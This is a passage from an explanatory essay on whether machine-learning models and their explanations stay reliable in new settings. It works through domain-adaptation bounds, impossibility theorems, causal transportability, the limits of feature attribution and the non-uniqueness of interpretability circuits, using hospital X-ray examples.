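Suppose the network is right for 90% of patients at both hospitals, but the share of correct predictions whose heatmap passes falls from 80% at the original hospital to 55% at the new one. Someone relying on external validation alone would have approved both the network and its heatmaps. The joint test would support using the predictions at the new hospital, but it would not support showing doctors the heatmaps as reasons for them.

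## What can be guaranteed without data from the new setting

A hospital needs its own images and diagnoses to run this joint test. Until it has collected them, a developer can guarantee a model's performance there only by making assumptions about how the new hospital differs from the old one. Theorists have worked out which assumptions are enough for such a guarantee, and some of the most natural assumptions are too weak to provide one.

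### A bound on the error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how often a model can be wrong in a target setting. For every model h in a set H of candidate models,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the model's error rates in the source and target settings. The distance term, ½d(S, T), is the largest change between the settings in how often two models in H disagree. The last term, λ, is the lowest total of source and target error that any single model in H achieves. (The full version adds a small allowance for estimating the distance from samples.)

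Suppose H contains only models A and B from the earlier example. They disagree on 9.5% of source patients and 50% of target patients, so the distance term is 0.405. B is wrong for 5% of patients in each setting, so λ is 0.10. The bound on A's target error is 0.05 + 0.405 + 0.10 = 0.555, slightly above its true error of 0.50. The bound for B is also 0.555, because the two models have the same source error and the other terms don't depend on the model, but B's true error is 0.05. So a high bound doesn't show that a model will fail, though a low one is still reassuring.

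A tester can use unlabelled inputs to estimate the distance, but not λ. Suppose another hospital has the same images but defines pneumonia so differently that A and B are each right only half the time. The tester would see the same 50% disagreement, but λ would be 0.55 and the bound would exceed 1, so it would guarantee nothing. As Ben-David and colleagues point out, anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately wouldn't need to adapt a source model.

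In their experiments, they treated λ as negligible. They trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of one type of product and tested them on clothing reviews. Reviewers use many of the same words to praise or criticize any product, so a single classifier could probably work well for all products. This assumption is reasonable for reviews, but it comes from knowledge of the task and not from the data.

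Even the distance is hard to measure. The researchers estimated it by training a classifier to tell the two types of review apart, which gives only a lower estimate. A guarantee needs an upper estimate, which is computationally intractable to find for the linear classifiers they used. With books or DVDs as the source, the distance term alone was well above 1/2, so the bound allowed more errors than guessing would produce. The estimates were still useful for comparing sources, since more distant products led to more errors on clothing reviews.

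### Why unlabelled data are not enough

A better training method might use the unlabelled target inputs to avoid these errors. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines when any such method could be guaranteed to work. It considers three assumptions, and the table shows what each pair guarantees. "Similar inputs" means a small distance d.

| Assumptions | Enough for a guarantee? |
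|---|---|
| Similar inputs; one model does well in both settings | Yes |
| Similar inputs; same P(y\|x) | No |
| One model does well in both settings; same P(y\|x) | No |

Assuming that P(y|x) stays the same, as it does in covariate shift, helps surprisingly little. In one example, each patient is a point on a line. Source patients are at odd-numbered positions and are all healthy, while target patients are at even-numbered positions and are all sick. No position appears in both settings, so P(y|x) never changes. The inputs are also similar, in that the two sets of points are spread along the line in almost the same way. But a model that fits the source data by predicting that everyone is healthy is wrong about every target patient.

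Without labels from the target hospital, no training method can guarantee better than 50% accuracy there. Two target hospitals could have patients at the same even-numbered positions, all sick at one hospital and all healthy at the other. A developer without target labels would have the same data in both cases, so any method would produce the same model. Its error rates at the two hospitals would add up to 100%, so it would be wrong at least half the time at one of them.

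Reweighted conformal prediction also assumes that P(y|x) stays the same. The method worked in the earlier example because every image was either clear or blurry, and the first hospital had several of each. Real X-rays are all different, so a developer must also assume something about how the diagnoses of similar images are related.

Reweighting can make a good model worse. Suppose a test gives each patient a value between 0 and 1, and the source patients are spread evenly over this range. Patients with values from 0.7 to 0.9 are healthy, and the rest are sick. The model can only use a single cut-off, labelling everyone below it sick and everyone above it healthy. The best cut-off is 0.7, which misclassifies the 10% of source patients above 0.9.

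The target hospital treats only patients above 0.9, so the model classifies them all as healthy. If these patients are sick, as they are at the source hospital, the model is always wrong, and reweighting fixes this by moving the cut-off to 1. If the target hospital defines the disease differently and these patients count as healthy, the original model is always right, and reweighting makes it always wrong. The developer has the same data in both cases.

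Another common approach trains a network to compute features that look alike in both settings while keeping the source error low. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows by counterexample that this doesn't guarantee success in the target setting either.

### Drawing the assumptions as a causal diagram

Knowing what differs between two settings can replace some of the missing data. In Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of *transportability*, a researcher draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and marks the variables whose causes may differ between the settings. Mathematical rules then determine whether a result from the original setting can be transferred to the new one, and by what formula.

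Suppose a treatment succeeds in 80% of young patients and 40% of old ones in a trial at one hospital, where 70% of patients are young. The overall success rate is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%. At a second hospital, only 30% of patients are young. If the diagram marks age as the only difference, the formula is

P_target(y | do(t)) = Σ_z P_source(y | do(t), z) P_target(z)

Here y is success, z is age group, and do(t) means that researchers assign the treatment rather than observing who receives it. The predicted rate is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52%. The second hospital has to supply its patients' ages but doesn't have to treat anyone first.

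The numbers alone don't determine the formula. Suppose the trial recorded whether patients booked online instead of their age. Treatment succeeded in 80% of patients who booked online and 40% of the rest, and the difference arises only because young people book online more often. At the first hospital 70% of patients book online, and at the second 30% do. If the second hospital's booking website is unreliable and its patients are the same age as the first hospital's, the success rate is still 68%, but a researcher whose diagram treated booking like age would predict 52%.

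A diagram can also leave out a difference. If the second hospital gives a lower dose that works for 60% of young patients and 30% of old ones, the true success rate there is 39%. The patients' ages would look as expected, so the researcher would discover the mistake only from treatment results. The guarantee therefore depends on the diagram being correct. Diagrams are also harder to draw for an X-ray network, whose inputs are pixels, than for a trial with a few named variables.

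### What attributions can't reveal about a model

Explanations are also hard to guarantee because some attribution methods can mislead even in the source setting. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies whether a feature's score shows how the model's output would change if that feature changed.

Suppose one network's predicted probability of disease rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.5 as a blood measurement goes from 0 to 1, and keeps rising after that. Another network's predicted probability rises from 0.1 at a measurement of 0 to 0.7 at 0.8, then falls to 0.5 at 1 and keeps falling. For a patient with a measurement of 1 and a reference of 0, SHAP and integrated gradients both give the measurement a score of 0.4 for either network. But a slightly higher measurement would raise the first network's probability and lower the second's.

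The theorem covers methods that are *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the model's average output on the reference data. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

There are also two conditions on the model and the data. The reference data must include values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. The family of possible models must also be flexible enough to behave in many ways outside that range, as neural networks normally are. Any rule that uses only the feature's score to decide between two kinds of behaviour then satisfies

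sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity and specificity are the shares of correct decisions for the two kinds of behaviour, each in the worst case over all possible models. The rule can't guarantee a higher sum of the two than tossing a coin, which gives exactly 1.

Real networks might be easier to explain than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions showed if the output was sensitive to a feature at all, and which direction of change in the feature would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they are weaker evidence about heatmaps that mark whole regions.

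The result doesn't apply to every question or method. A gradient correctly shows the effect of a small enough change, and all these methods work for linear models. A user can also change the feature many times and run the model on each version. The researchers calculated that if a model has ten features and its output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of sensitive cases without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, but the user doesn't need to know the correct answers, so a hospital could use this approach on its own patients' data.

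Rankings of features have a related problem when features are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, concludes that no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete ("complete" means that it puts all the features in order). If models A and B came from two training runs on the same data, a faithful ranking would put the scanner mark first for A and the lung shadow first for B. A ranking that stayed the same for both would therefore be wrong about one of them.

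### Several explanations of one network

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to find the algorithm that a network has learned and where the network carries it out. Even a complete explanation of this kind may not be the only one possible. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for a huge number of possible explanations to be checked.

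One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Researchers found 85 *circuits* in it, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own. When they interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, they found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms and searching for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. To check a match, they replaced a neuron's value with its value for a different input and tested whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

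As the two hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number, with no significant further change beyond four tasks.

These counts overstate how much the explanations disagree about the algorithm, because Méloux and colleagues also count explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. They acknowledge that the networks are very different from large language models. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

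Explanations that agree on every source input can make opposite predictions in a new setting. Consider two formulas for XOR, where max(0, z) means z if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

P = |x₁ − x₂|  
Q = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| x₁, x₂ | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

If the source data contain only zeros and ones, no test on them can favour either formula. If the target setting also has uncertain readings of 0.5, at least one of the formulas is wrong about the network. Fine-tuning will also make the two explanations predict different effects if it changes neurons that only one of them relies on. A random-network control wouldn't help choose between them, because both may describe something the network learned.

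### Do explanations have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation needn't be unique for practical purposes, and may be good enough if it lets people predict and control what a network does. They describe a dispute over a method for locating an algorithm's variables in a network's activations. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that the method's interventions could activate normally dormant pathways and so give a misleading account of the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that the explanations were still useful for predicting and manipulating the model.

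This is a strong reply for someone who uses the model only in the source setting. With inputs of 0 and 1, an engineer could rely on either P or Q. But a formula that is useful in one setting may not be useful in another, so the engineer would have to test both formulas again on readings of 0.5. This is easy if such readings are available, because the engineer can compare each formula with the network's output without knowing the correct answer.

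Another response is to set stricter requirements for explanations. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter causal tests, which would require an explanation to account for the whole network and justify leaving any part out. They also discuss checking explanations against several criteria at once. But they doubt that a unique explanation is always achievable, since classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different underlying quantities and make the same predictions.

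### How researchers rate the problem

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security. Respondents rated an area's importance by whether solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, and its tractability by whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

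Experts rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable on that scale. Some involved security engineering, such as protecting a model's weights from theft. The others involved understanding models deeply, including their mechanisms, and extracting the knowledge they contain. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these areas need larger programmes lasting several years, so the low tractability ratings don't mean that experts consider the problems unsolvable.

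The survey evidence is thin, since only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and they rated only areas they knew. The top-ranked area, which concerns how abilities emerge as models grow, had three ratings for importance and four for tractability. The survey also closed in March 2025, so it doesn't reflect later progress.

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a ranking because existing overviews, including the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025), didn't provide one. The Singapore Consensus divides research into three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them in use. Reliability in new settings matters for all three.

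In its 2026 research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences says that the ability to predict how models will behave under new conditions is limited, especially when they act as agents. It asks what arguments would justify relying on an evaluation or a detector, such as a lie detector, outside the settings in which researchers tested it, and what evidence would show that such reliance was a mistake. The funder wants researchers to answer these questions, so the agenda shows that it considers them open, but not how many researchers agree.

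### Would broader training data solve the problem?

A more optimistic view is that developers can train models on such varied data that few settings will be truly new. The theory partly supports this. Ben-David and colleagues extended their bound to several sources and showed that a mixture of them can be closer to the target than any single source. If one hospital treats only children and another only adults, their combined data may closely resemble those of a hospital that treats both.

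There is also some practical evidence that a model can work in a new setting without data from it, such as CLIP's good results on standard tests of new domains. CLIP's training data may already have included similar images. This may not matter to a user, since broad training is supposed to make new settings familiar. But if the data did include similar images, the results don't show how CLIP would do in a setting its training data missed.

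Some settings will probably remain poorly covered, as Yoruba is in web text. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner proved that the amount of data needed to adapt to a new setting can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. They also found that much of this data can be unlabelled examples from the new setting. These are often cheap to collect, but a developer can't collect them before knowing what the new setting is.

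More source data may not help at all once a developer has enough labelled target examples. In Ben-David and colleagues' calculations for a single source, with values close to those in the review experiments, the threshold was about 3,130 labelled target examples. Beyond that, their bound was lowest for a model trained on the target examples alone, even if the developer had unlimited source data.

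Broad training also can't settle a question whose answer depends on the setting. When hospitals define pneumonia differently, a model needs to know which definition applies. Unlike the X-ray networks discussed here, a language model can at least read the definition in its instructions. With agents, developers may also find it harder to anticipate every situation, because an agent's actions affect what it encounters next.

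The case for broader data is weaker for explanations than for predictions. Training a model on more languages doesn't extend a probe or dictionary fitted to English text, and it changes the weights that these tools describe. Researchers would have to refit the tools on broader data too. Training the small XOR networks on up to four tasks reduced the number of competing explanations, which is hopeful, but nobody has shown that this happens in large models.
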